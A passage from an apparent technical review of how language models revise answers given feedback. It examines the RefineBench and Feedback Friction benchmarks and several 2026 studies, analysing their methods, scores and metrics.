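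These checks would probably miss a comment like the one about the cubic, which gives the whole calculation but not the result. In an example that Cupiał and colleagues print, a grid puzzle requires copying a shape into the four arms of a cross, and the critic states the correct rotation for every arm, so the student only has to draw the grid. Their audit covered two of the four tasks, neither of them programming, with a single 26-billion-parameter model as the student. It therefore doesn't explain how Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters rose from 1.8% to 21.3% in competitive programming. That model solved almost nothing in ten attempts on its own, so the comments probably supplied most of the algorithm.

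## RefineBench, 2025: 34 models given the points they missed

In MINT, GPT-4 wrote a new comment on every draft, so some models may have received better advice than others. RefineBench avoids this by using a checklist, set before any model answers, of the points a good response to each exam question should cover. After each attempt, the model is told which points it missed. Lee and colleagues tested 34 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, from one with 1.5 billion parameters to the leading commercial models of mid-2025.

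### Exam questions with a checklist

The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 domains. Almost half are in mathematics or statistics, 19% in the humanities and social sciences, and 14% in law. They come from the essay exams of three South Korean universities, the California bar exam, Stanford University, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions that experts wrote to be difficult for leading models. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions about the response.

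Some institutions supplied their own marking criteria. For most problems, though, Lee and colleagues had language models draft the checklist from the question and a reference answer, then corrected it by hand. They dropped the 1.1% of items that the reference answer seemed to fail. Experts with doctorates checked 854 items and found 96.1% suitable.

GPT-4.1 checks whether a model's response meets each item on a checklist. In guided refinement, the model receives the unmet items as instructions for its next version, up to a fifth version. A response passes only if it meets every item.

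Self-refinement is the control: the model gets no feedback and can either keep improving its response or stop if it finds nothing left to refine. The control is imperfect because the feedback in guided refinement also tells the model that something is missing. Without that signal, a model may treat an incomplete response as finished. On average, self-refining models stopped around the third or fourth turn. They can also spoil a response that already passes. This seems not to happen in guided refinement, where no model's pass rate falls from one turn to the next, probably because a response that meets every item needs no further revision.

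### A question about social mobility

One of the questions from Sogang University in Seoul includes five passages. Passage A defines social mobility as movement between classes and argues that it helps a society develop. Passage B compares countries by inequality and by how closely children's incomes follow their parents'. Passage C shows that the top American universities admit more students from privileged backgrounds. Passage D argues that meritocracy in the United States has produced an elite that tolerates inequality, and Passage E describes declining mobility in South Korea. The student must explain the data in B and C using A, and then use A and D to discuss the implications for South Korea.

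Suppose a model explains the data well but treats Passage D only as a complaint about American leaders. One of the ten checklist items asks whether the response identifies the passage's argument that a meritocratic society doesn't necessarily eliminate inequality. GPT-4.1 should mark this item as unmet. A simple rewording then turns the question into an instruction that the response "should" identify this argument. The model can comply by adding a sentence that nearly repeats the instruction.

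Another item requires a discussion of the implications for South Korea, drawing on the main points of all the passages. A model that misses it is told what kind of discussion the markers want but still has to work out the content.

### Scores by model size

The table shows pass rates for open models. The recovered share compares the fifth guided version with the first draft. Starting from the fifth self-refined version instead would change these shares by about one percentage point.

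| Model | Parameters (active, if fewer) | First draft | Self-refinement, fifth version | Guided, fifth version | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405B | 6.1% | 5.8% | 64.9% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B (17B) | 6.3% | 5.3% | 64.3% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B (17B) | 6.5% | 4.7% | 59.2% | 56% |
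| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 8.5% | 8.6% | 88.1% | 87% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 30B (3B) | 20.9% | 19.3% | 89.5% | 87% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 80B (3B) | 19.2% | 18.7% | 72.7% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 1.5B | 0.5% | 0.2% | 22.7% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 7B | 2.7% | 1.6% | 44.8% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 14B | 5.8% | 5.2% | 53.2% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 32B | 6.2% | 3.7% | 57.6% | 55% |
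| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 70B | 6.5% | 6.6% | 59.3% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B (37B) | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% | 91% |

The distilled models are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output. Their recovered share rises steadily with size. Llama 3.1 improves greatly from 8 to 70 billion parameters but does slightly worse at 405 billion. Lee and colleagues also ran guided refinement on two smaller Llamas, which reached 1.8% with 1 billion parameters and 20.9% with 3 billion. The distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters passed 22.7% of the problems, though it is not much larger than the smallest Llama, so any minimum size must depend on how developers trained the model.

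The strict scoring exaggerates the effect of size among the distilled models. On average, the fifth version met 52% of checklist items at 1.5 billion parameters, 76% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion, 76% at 32 billion and 77% at 70 billion. Above 7 billion parameters, the larger models completed the whole checklist more often but met hardly any more items on average.

Smaller models also had more to fix, because each model revised its own draft. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's first drafts met only 18% of the items, so a typical revision had to address about eight instructions at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first drafts met 72.5%, so it usually had fewer than three to address. This difference may explain part of the gap between small and large models.

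By the fifth turn, ten of the 16 commercial models score above 90%, but among the eight open models with at least 70 billion total parameters, only DeepSeek-R1 does. That makes 11 of 24 overall, which contradicts Lee and colleagues' statement that most models in these two groups score above 90%.

Differences between families matter at least as much as size. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scores 18 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, although they came out within a few months of each other. Qwen3 Instruct beats the largest Llama by almost 25 points with about a thirteenth of its total parameters and less than a hundredth of its active ones, though Qwen3 is a year newer, so the gap also reflects a year of progress in training. Active parameters are a poor predictor of guided refinement across families, and total parameters are not much better.

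### Revisions that lose earlier points

After one revision, the largest Llama had a pass rate of 45.0%, slightly ahead of the 70-billion-parameter version's 43.2%. After the next revision, its pass rate rose to 54.9%, but the average share of items met fell from 82.8% to 78.3%. Some responses gained their last missing points, while others lost points they had already covered.

The smaller of these two Llamas, both Llama 4 models and GPT-4o show the same pattern, with item scores that rise in the second version, fall in the third and rise again in the fourth. RefineBench's method may explain this. The feedback lists only the items the model missed, and GPT-4.1 marks only the latest version. If a model misses one point and writes just the missing paragraph, it follows the instruction but loses credit for everything it left out. The next list of missed items is then long, which prompts the model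 to write a full response again. Claude Opus 4.1's item score, by contrast, rises in every revision, and its pass rate reaches 98.4%, the highest of any model.

DeepSeek-R1 lost points even without feedback. Its second answer met about 44% of the items and its third about a third. Between those two answers, 43% of the items it had met became unmet. It also wrote about 70% less reasoning after the first turn. In one example, a probability problem about throwing balls into boxes, its third-turn reasoning shows that it mainly checked the existing solution and concluded that no changes were needed. If its reply reported only this conclusion, GPT-4.1 would have found few of the required points in it.

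### Why self-refinement barely helped

Self-refinement changed the 34 models' pass rates by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final score, 31.3%, but it started at 29.5%. Letting it reason for longer raised its scores without making it improve much more from turn to turn. Some gains were larger in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0.

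Lee and colleagues gave two models the whole checklist, without indicating which items their answers had missed, to test whether models fail to identify what is missing or are unable to add it. The models could still stop whenever they judged their answers complete.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 70B, second version | Llama 3.1 70B, fifth version | Gemini 2.5 Pro, second version | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fifth version |
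|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 4.8% | 4.6% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| The whole checklist | 45.0% | 48.2% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Only the items it missed | 43.2% | 69.7% | 76.4% | 94.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can refine their responses but struggle to identify what needs fixing. This is a reasonable reading, but the checklist also gives the models new information about the task. A student who omits the limits of meritocracy from the sociology essay may understand Passage D but not know that the markers expect this point. Rereading the draft might not reveal the omission.

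The scores for the second version support this explanation. After one revision, the Llama did about as well with the whole checklist as with the list of missed items, so learning which points it had missed didn't seem to help. Gemini gained about 6 points from this information and 40 from seeing the checklist. The specific feedback made a large difference for both models only in later turns, perhaps because it showed that they hadn't finished.

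A useful further control would include the checklist with the original question. If first drafts then scored nearly as high as revised drafts do now, most of the apparent gain from revision would come from a clearer description of the task.

### Half the feedback

When Lee and colleagues gave models only half of the checklist items as feedback, the models generally incorporated those points but still struggled with the rest. The partial feedback apparently did little to help them find the other omissions. A person who asks for two changes to an essay therefore can't count on the model to fix a third problem they didn't mention.

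This result is ambiguous in the same way as the self-refinement result. Some of the withheld points may be errors the model could find by checking its work, while others may be expectations it could only guess. To separate the two, researchers could withhold only points that any careful reader of the question would recognize as necessary.

### Reasoning models and the token limit

Reasoning models were slightly better at self-refinement. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 has an Instruct and a Thinking version, both released in July 2025. Without feedback, the Thinking version gained 1.4 points and the Instruct version lost 1.6. But in guided refinement, the Instruct version finished 12 points ahead. GPT-5 also finished well below the older GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model.

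The last two columns of the next table help explain these results by showing the average share of checklist items met by the responses that failed. For example, 79.0% of GPT-5's fifth versions met every item, and the average across all its fifth versions was 81.1% of items. The 21.0% that failed therefore contributed only 2.1 points to that average, so they met about 10% of their items.

| Model | Type | First draft | Guided, fifth version | Recovered share | Items met in failed first drafts | Items met in failed fifth versions |
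|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 20.9% | 89.5% | 87% | 54% | 66% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | Reasoning | 16.0% | 77.5% | 73% | 46% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 23.4% | 95.5% | 94% | 58% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 27.5% | 79.0% | 71% | 36% | 10% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 19.5% | 98.2% | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 29.5% | 94.7% | 92% | 61% | 70% |

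GPT-5's failed responses missed almost every point on the checklist, which suggests that many were blank or incomplete. A model that had trouble acting on feedback would typically miss only a few. The likely cause is a limit of 10,000 tokens per response, which a long chain of thought can use up before the model writes an answer. In the next turn, the model would receive almost the entire checklist and might run out of tokens again.

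GPT-5's first drafts passed twice as often as those of Gemini 2.0 Flash but met fewer items on average (53.4% against 57.5%). A strong model that sometimes gave no answer would produce this combination. GPT-5 could also have scored badly later by writing only the requested additions, as the Llamas may have done, but that can't explain the results for its first drafts.

A rough calculation shows how much the limit could matter for the two Qwen models. Suppose the Thinking model's genuine failures met 66% of their items, as the Instruct model's did, and its other failures were blank. About 15% of the fifth versions of its answers would then be blank, and it would have passed about 92% of the rest, slightly more than the Instruct model passed. Only a count of the truncated responses could confirm this. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might change the trends.

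Reasoning training doesn't itself prevent a model from using feedback. o3-mini reached 98.2% with the same token limit, and DeepSeek-R1 did better than any other open model. The distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama scored about 10 points lower than the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, though DeepSeek built it from the later Llama 3.3, so the comparison is inexact. With expert critiques in ConvCodeWorld, a similarly distilled Llama also did slightly worse than the ordinary model. These results give little reason to think that reasoning training makes a model better at following explicit revision instructions.

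### How much a checklist item reveals

Some checklist items contain the answer. In one ecology problem, the model has to identify which three of eight descriptions of mimicry and other defences are entirely correct. One item includes the correct numbers, 1, 4 and 8. If the model misses this item, it is given the answer and only has to copy it and adjust the explanation.

Other items reveal almost nothing about the answer. In another problem, the model must identify who played white in a chess game from its moves. The answer is Magnus Carlsen, but the item checks only whether the response identifies the right player. After a wrong guess, this feedback would show only that the model has to try another name. Pass rates that combine both kinds of problem don't show whether a model carried out a correction it was given or found one itself.

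The chess problem also shows a weakness in the marking. GPT-4.1 is given the question, the response and the checklist, but not the reference answer. Unless a checklist item includes the solution, GPT-4.1 has to identify who played the game or check the mathematics itself. Its own first drafts passed only 23.4% of the problems, so it often marks answers to questions that it couldn't fully answer.

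Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's marks with experts' judgements on one item from each of a sample of 100 problems and found 90% agreement. If GPT-4.1 randomly rejected one in ten of the items that a response had met, a perfect response to a ten-item problem would pass only about 35% of the time. The best models would then have been very unlikely to reach 98%, even with four revisions. GPT-4.1 therefore probably errs more often by accepting items that a response hasn't met, which would inflate the pass rates. For example, it might accept a confident derivation with a wrong result if the item requires a derivation but doesn't state the correct number.

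This uncertainty matters most for mathematics and statistics, which make up almost half of the benchmark. The near-perfect scores contrast with the results of *Feedback Friction*, a 2025 study in which reasoning models given near-complete corrections still plateaued on mathematics.

### Checklist items and human critiques

The feedback in RefineBench resembles the unmet lines of a marking scheme. Each item usually concerns one point and states what the response should contain. Together, the items cover everything that affects the score. Human critics often miss faults, combine several requests in one sentence, or care about something a marking scheme leaves out.

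Checklist items also don't describe the draft, so a model that ignored Passage D would receive the same instruction as one that misread it. By contrast, the critic in Scheurer and colleagues' experiment asked GPT-3 to drop the word "committed" from a particular summary. To follow that critique, the model had to find the word and change the sentence around it. In RefineBench, a model can often succeed by adding a sentence or writing a new response that covers the list.

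RefineBench doesn't include deliberately mistaken feedback. When GPT-4.1 wrongly marks an item as unmet, the model is told to fix something already right, and it gains nothing by objecting. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model would reject a bad critique.

The version of the paper that Lee and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICLR conference covers the same 34 models, all released by September 2025. Newer models have little room to improve on the best guided scores, which are already close to 100%. They have much more room to improve in self-refinement, where the best model of 2025 still failed more than two-thirds of the problems.

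## Feedback Friction, 2025: reasoning models given near-complete corrections

RefineBench's best models passed almost every problem once they were told which points they had missed, but some checklist items revealed the answer. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a harder case, in which a critic that is given the correct answer explains the mistake without revealing that answer. The models tested include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without a long chain of thought. Each model had up to ten rounds per question, and all of them stopped improving before they had solved every question the researchers thought they should have been able to solve with the feedback.

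### Ten rounds with the answer hidden

A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model, the critic, receives the question, the solver's attempts, the correct answer and, where one exists, a worked solution. The critic is told to explain which steps were wrong or how to reach the right answer, without revealing that answer. If the final answer still appears in the explanation, a program replaces it with a placeholder. The solver then tries again, given all its earlier answers and the feedback on each. A question counts as solved once the solver answers it correctly, so accuracy can't fall from one round to the next.

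Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of feedback. At the lowest level, the solver is told only that its answer is wrong. At the middle level, the solver sees the correct answer and writes an explanation of its mistake, then tries again without seeing the answer. At the highest level, GPT-4.1 mini writes the explanation. Claude 3.7 and the reasoning model o4-mini were no better than GPT-4.1 mini as critics in the researchers' preliminary tests.

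The solvers are Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The Claude models received only the highest grade of feedback because of the cost. The experiment can't test for a size threshold because it includes no small models, but it can show what large models still fail to do with good feedback.

| Test | Questions | What the critic receives |
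|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 competition problems in mathematics | Answer and worked solution |
| MATH-500 | 500 mathematics problems | Answer and worked solution |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, four options | Answer and worked solution |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects, four options | Answer only |
| MMLU Pro | Harder exam questions, up to ten options | Answer only |
| TriviaQA and PopQA | Factual questions | Answer only |
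| Five-digit multiplication | 450 products | Answer and steps from a template |
| Hexadecimal multiplication | Products of five-digit numbers in base 16 | Answer and steps from a template |

In the hexadecimal task, the numbers look like ordinary base-10 numbers, but the solver has to read them in base 16, which uses the letters A to F as digits for ten to fifteen. The product of 69837 and 17635 is then 9A3BDDD63. The task tests whether a model can follow unfamiliar rules instead of multiplying in the usual way.

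### Where the scores level off

With GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, accuracy typically rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then slowed. The best models finished 15 to 25% below their target on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model passed 20% on the hexadecimal version. With extended thinking, Claude solved about half the AIME problems at the first attempt, compared with 20 to 35% for the other models, but it still levelled off well below the target.

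Explaining the errors raised accuracy much more than telling the models only that their answers were wrong. With explanations, Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, gains of 26.7 and 10.6 percentage points over the simpler feedback. These gains recovered 50% of its remaining shortfall from perfect accuracy on AIME and 75% on GPQA. Scout gained 33.3 and 13.1 points, and Llama 3.3 gained 26.7 and 6.6.

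The AIME figures come from only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. A shortfall of 15 to 25 points is about five to seven problems, and Scout's larger gain compared with Maverick's is a difference of two problems. A score of 80% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 7 points, so the shortfall is too large to be sampling noise, but its exact size is uncertain.

### How the researchers set the target

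Jiang and colleagues define the target as the accuracy of an ideal model that incorporates all the feedback it receives. They print no formula for it, but refer readers to their classification of the errors that remained after the last round, and they note that faulty feedback lowers the target. The calculation is therefore probably

target = final accuracy + (100 − final accuracy) × share of remaining errors due to resistance

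where *resistance* is the researchers' term for a failure to incorporate clear and accurate feedback. If a model finishes at 80% and resistance accounts for 70% of its remaining errors, its target is 94%. By this formula, a model falls short of its target whenever even one of its errors counts as resistance. The claim that models plateau below their targets is then only as good as the classification of the errors.

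The researchers used o4-mini to classify the two Claude models' errors. The table shows the shares caused by resistance to feedback and by faulty feedback. The rest, at most 7.4%, had other causes, such as an ambiguous question or an answer in the wrong format.

| | Without thinking: resistance | Without thinking: faulty feedback | With thinking: resistance | With thinking: faulty feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
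| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 28.0% | 62.8% | 30.8% |
| GPQA | 100% | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 25.0% | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Faulty feedback caused over a quarter of the lasting errors on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, where the critic had no worked solution. One question was about the best legal argument for a homeowner who had missed two insurance payments before her house burned down. GPT-4.1 mini wrote that an insurer's duty to pay typically depends on premiums being paid on time, which steered the solver away from the correct argument.

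Two people checked samples of o4-mini's classifications and agreed with 96% of them. Jiang and colleagues say they sampled 50 errors per task, but AIME has only 30 problems and one of the two models solved about half of them at its first attempt, so the two can't have left 50 unsolved. The GPQA shares for Claude with thinking are exactly what a six-to-one split of seven errors would give, so they may describe only seven questions.

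The labels also leave the cause of a failure unclear. The instructions for o4-mini list six categories, including one for problems beyond the model's knowledge, but the paper doesn't explain how these became the three it reports. Resistance is described simply as a failure to incorporate feedback properly, which would also fit a solver that understood the correction but couldn't do the mathematics.

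### Failures of understanding and of execution

One example in the paper shows how hard this distinction is to draw. A point falls at random inside a rectangle with centre *O*, and the problem is to find the probability that it lies closer to *O* than to any corner. Scout answered 1/4, assuming that the nearer region is a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. GPT-4.1 mini explained that the region's boundary consists of slanted lines, the perpendicular bisectors of the segments from *O* to the corners. When Jiang and colleagues asked Scout whether it had changed its view of the problem, it said yes and repeated the point about the slanted lines. On its second attempt, it mentioned the bisectors, but then described the region as a square and again answered 1/4.

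The correct answer is 1/2. If the rectangle is divided into four equal quarters that meet at *O*, the bisector in each quarter cuts it in half, and the half next to *O* is the nearer region. The critic hadn't supplied this step. Scout could restate the correction but may not have been able to turn it into a solution. It could also have repeated the critic's wording without understanding it, because agreeing with a critique is much easier than using it.

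In another example that the researchers present as resistance, the model may have been right. The question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution. Scout chose wheat, citing the work of the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The critic told it to look for the earliest crop instead, without naming it, and Scout chose wheat again. Borlaug began breeding wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, before the high-yielding rice varieties of the 1960s, so wheat seems a defensible answer even if it doesn't match the test's answer key.

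Multiple-choice questions provide the clearest evidence that more than ability is involved. A solver that crossed out each rejected option would reach the right one by its fourth attempt at a four-option question, without knowing anything about the subject. The models often stayed with the same one or two options for several rounds, although Jiang and colleagues had worried that they would use this shortcut. With no explanations, Maverick still had about 14% of the GPQA questions wrong at the end. It was told that its earlier choices were wrong, though it was instructed only to answer again, not to avoid them.

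The hexadecimal results are harder to interpret. The critic could reveal every intermediate product and had to hide only the last sum. In the printed template, a solver that received all the other lines would have only one addition left, 30B86DD63 + 698370000. A solver that failed at that point may have ignored the feedback or may have been unable to add in base 16. The critic also had trouble with this arithmetic, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some of its explanations were faulty.

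Correct feedback can work almost every time when a model is able to make the repair. The larger model tested by Don-Yehiya and colleagues fixed 95.6% of the errors planted in good answers when given feedback. By contrast, the lasting errors in Feedback Friction are on questions that the solver couldn't answer in ten rounds.

Another measurement by Jiang and colleagues also suggests that ability matters. They had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times without feedback, then grouped the questions by how often it was right.

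| MMLU Pro questions that Llama 3.3 answers correctly | Number | First attempt | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% of the time | 257 | 8.6% | 69.6% |
| 10 to 20% of the time | 45 | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| 20 to 30% of the time | 39 | 46.2% | 89.7% |
| At least 90% of the time | 570 | 97.7% | 100% |

About three-quarters of the questions that stayed unsolved came from the top row, which contains questions the model almost never answered correctly alone. Jiang and colleagues found no pattern that held across all the tests, and the GPQA groups are too small to show one clearly. Feedback can also work well on top-row questions. The model eventually solved more than two-thirds of them, though some of that gain came from extra attempts.

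### Familiarity, difficulty and confidence

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models are harder to correct on well-known subjects, as they should be if they resist correction because they have seen a fact many times in training. On PopQA, they found no consistent relationship between Llama 3.3's accuracy and familiarity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views for the people and things in each question.

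"Feedback Friction" tested whether difficulty explains the plateau by comparing five-digit with six-digit multiplication. Scout got 2.2% of the five-digit products and 0.9% of the six-digit ones right at its first attempt, but improved more on the six-digit ones. This makes the number of steps an unlikely explanation for the plateau in multiplication. It doesn't rule out that a model lacks particular knowledge or a skill that an AIME problem requires.

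Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the three Llama models failed on the same questions. On MMLU Pro, at least one model failed on 163 questions, and all three failed on 30 of these, or 18%. They conclude that failures are mostly specific to each model. But the test had about 1,200 questions, and if the models' failures were unrelated, all three would be expected to fail on fewer than one. Some questions are evidently much harder for every model, or have faulty answer keys. The overlap is about what chance would produce only on five-digit multiplication, where it is one question out of 141.

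Confidence is the one explanation on which the researchers changed their minds. They first measured it by the average probability that the solver gave to each token of its first answer:

confidence = exp((1/*T*) × Σ log *p*ₜ)

*T* is the number of tokens and *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t*. On five-digit multiplication, the value calculated from these did not predict which answers the model would correct. On other tests, it predicted whether the first answer was right but did not predict well how much the model would improve.

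In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues report that confidence does predict resistance to feedback when they measure confidence by *semantic entropy*. To calculate it, researchers sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same, and compute −Σ *q* log *q*, where *q* is each group's share of the answers. The result is zero if the model always gives the same answer and 0.69 if it gives two answers equally often. Answers were hardest to correct on low-entropy questions, where the model was most consistent. Token probabilities may not have shown this because they also depend on wording. A model can assign similar probabilities to several ways of phrasing its working and still reach the same answer every time.

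Models may resist changing their first answer, but chance could also explain this result. Even if it ignores the feedback, a model whose answers vary is more likely to reach the right one in a later round than a model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample, which has almost no chance. Separating the two possibilities would require comparing results with and without the critic's explanations on questions of equal entropy.

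### Making the solver try something new

The Llama models ran at a *temperature* of zero, so they always chose the most probable token. This could make a solver repeat itself, so Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature by 0.15 each round for Scout and Maverick. The answers became more varied, but accuracy hardly improved. Open questions have too many possible wrong answers for variety alone to help much.

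Feedback Friction then combined the rising temperature with a filter. The solver wrote 25 answers in each round, a program discarded any that matched an earlier wrong answer, and one of the remaining answers became the next attempt. This worked better than raising the temperature alone on both multiple-choice and open questions, although every test still ended below its target. Repeated wrong answers therefore cause part of the plateau.

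On multiple-choice questions, a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would soon run out of wrong options. A question can therefore stay unsolved only if all 25 answers in a round keep repeating options already marked wrong or are unusable. These failures mean that either the solver finds no argument for the right option, or it doesn't treat the earlier rejections as evidence.

### What retries contribute

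Retries without feedback also produce a curve that rises quickly and then flattens, so that shape alone doesn't show resistance to feedback. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test on any attempt, and a 2% chance for each problem in the other half. It solves 26% of the problems on the first attempt, 51% within four attempts and 59% within ten. Progress slows because the model soon solves most of the easier problems and rarely solves the harder ones.

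*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) measures this effect with code models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In one condition, the model starts afresh on each attempt without seeing its earlier programs. In the others, it sees its failed program with either the results of running it or an uninformative placebo. In every condition, roughly half of the attainable gain came by the second attempt and almost none after the seventh. Starting afresh worked best for the two smaller models and about as well as the other conditions for the largest. Showing the real results instead of the placebo added at most 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Showing the failed program with only the placebo lowered the smaller models' pass rates by 6 to 7 points compared with starting afresh.

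*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found much the same in another test of small code models. Showing a model its own failed program lowered its performance, and good feedback made up for the loss but did no better than fresh attempts. This interpretation relies partly on a comparison that reversed in a separate sample of problems.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison with the simplest feedback shows that explanations helped large models. They did not include a condition with fresh attempts, so they could not measure how much the long record of failures hurt those models. That record includes every wrong answer the solver has given, and models tend to copy text that is already in their input. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), models with 0.14 to 1.24 billion parameters became more likely to make a faulty tool call (a command to another program) after seeing a record of the call and its failure,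 mostly because of copying.

A later experiment makes copying a less likely explanation for the plateau. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) points out that the earlier study built its faulty calls by altering correct ones, so many were mistakes the models would rarely have made themselves. Seeing such a mistake made the models more likely to make it. The record lowered the chance of repetition, though not to zero, when a model was already likely to make the mistake. Preference tuning also removed most of the tendency to copy. The solvers in Feedback Friction had been tuned to follow instructions and saw their own mistakes, so the record probably prevented some repetition but not all.

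### Reasoning models after Claude 3.7

In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept solving more Python and Java problems over repeated rounds of feedback, while the non-reasoning models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini often stalled after one or two. The two DeepSeek models make an especially useful comparison because they have the same architecture and size. The paper attributes the difference to reasoning, which it argues lets a model turn feedback into useful changes.

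This result doesn't contradict the plateau in Claude 3.7. The feedback came from running the programs, not from a critic that knew the answer, and a model can improve steadily without ever solving every problem it should. The scores are also cumulative, so a reasoning model would score higher if its new attempts were more likely to succeed, even if it made no better use of the feedback. This could also explain the gains that Klissarov and colleagues saw in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 over several rounds of comments.

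It is therefore uncertain whether the reasoning models of 2026 would still plateau in the original loop. A repeat would need expert-checked answer keys and questions harder than those in GPQA, on which Maverick already finished at 96.5%. It would also need one condition with fresh attempts and another in which the solver receives the whole worked solution except for the final answer. If a model still failed in the second condition, the critic's explanations would be unlikely to be the cause.

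## Separating the use of feedback from general ability: two studies of 2026

In the Feedback Friction experiment, a model that failed to correct its answer might have ignored the feedback or been unable to solve the problem. The two causes are easier to tell apart when the correction is short. Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted small errors into good answers and had a large and a small model revise the same drafts, with and without feedback. The small model gained almost four times as many percentage points from feedback, but the large one corrected a greater share of the errors it missed without feedback.

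### The same flawed drafts for both models

The drafts started as answers by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 500 hard questions from real users, many about software, mathematics and logic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote four flawed versions of each answer: one swapped a cause with its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one replaced a key name or number with a related one, and one reversed a logical condition. A replacement might, for example, change an instruction to load a table of data with pandas, a Python library made for this, so that it named another library, numpy. Gemini also wrote the feedback, giving the correction in a sentence or two as a hurried user would.

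Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, then revised each draft twice, once with the feedback and once without it as a control. In the control, the models were asked to look for gaps and inaccuracies and then write a better answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision had corrected the planted error.

Both models correct the same drafts, so neither has more or harder errors to fix. ConvCodeWorld also gave its models identical drafts, but it had no control, so it couldn't account for errors the models would have noticed by themselves.

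The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 complaints from recorded conversations between people and various models. They used Gemini 3 Flash to discard complaints that reflected only one user's wishes, such as a complaint that a pasta recipe wasn't vegan when the user hadn't asked for a vegan one.

| | Planted errors: Gemini 3 Flash | Planted errors: Qwen3-8B | Real complaints: Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaints: Qwen3-8B |
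|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed without feedback | 86.3% | 42.7% | 70% | 26% |
| Fixed with feedback | 95.6% | 77.9% | 89% | 53% |
| Raw gain over the control | 9 points | 35 points | 19 points | 27 points |
| Recovered share over the control | 68% | 61% | 63% | 36% |
| Factor by which the odds of a fix rose | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

### Which model used the feedback better?

Out of 1,000 drafts with planted errors, Gemini would leave 137 uncorrected without feedback and 44 with it, so feedback adds 93 corrections. Qwen would leave 573 uncorrected without feedback and 221 with it, so feedback adds 352. Raw gain counts these extra corrections, which are what a user gets from writing a critique. It is larger for Qwen because Qwen misses more without help.

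Recovered share divides a model's extra corrections with feedback by the number of errors it leaves uncorrected without feedback. Gemini leaves 137 errors uncorrected and makes 93 extra corrections, for a share of 68%. Qwen leaves 573 and makes 352, for a share of 61%. This is closer to a measure of skill at using feedback, because Gemini doesn't lose credit for the 863 errors it could correct alone.

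The comparison still isn't entirely fair. The models started from the same drafts, but Gemini missed errors that even a strong model overlooks, while Qwen also missed many that are easier to spot. Comparing the models only on errors that both miss without feedback would be fairer. The researchers have published their data, so others could do this.

Qwen's gain from feedback on the planted errors is again larger than Gemini's when measured by the odds of a correction, which are the number of corrected errors for each uncorrected one. Feedback multiplied Qwen's odds by 4.7 and Gemini's by 3.4. Statisticians often use odds to compare groups that start far apart, because a rise from 90% to 95% then counts as about as large as one from 50% to 68%. On the real complaints, feedback multiplied both models' odds by nearly the same factor.

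Education researchers have had the same difficulty with recovered share, which they call normalized gain. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which men seemed to learn more than women by this measure but not by any other, including grades and exams.

The planted errors therefore don't establish that the large model was better at using feedback. Its lead in recovered share is only about twice the standard error and varies with the kind of error. Gemini recovered more of the swapped causes (79% against 55%) and omissions (66% against 60%), while Qwen recovered slightly more of the replaced names (68% against 65%) and reversed conditions (65% against 61%). To restore a name, a model only has to copy it from the feedback, whereas correcting a swapped cause may require changing the surrounding sentences.

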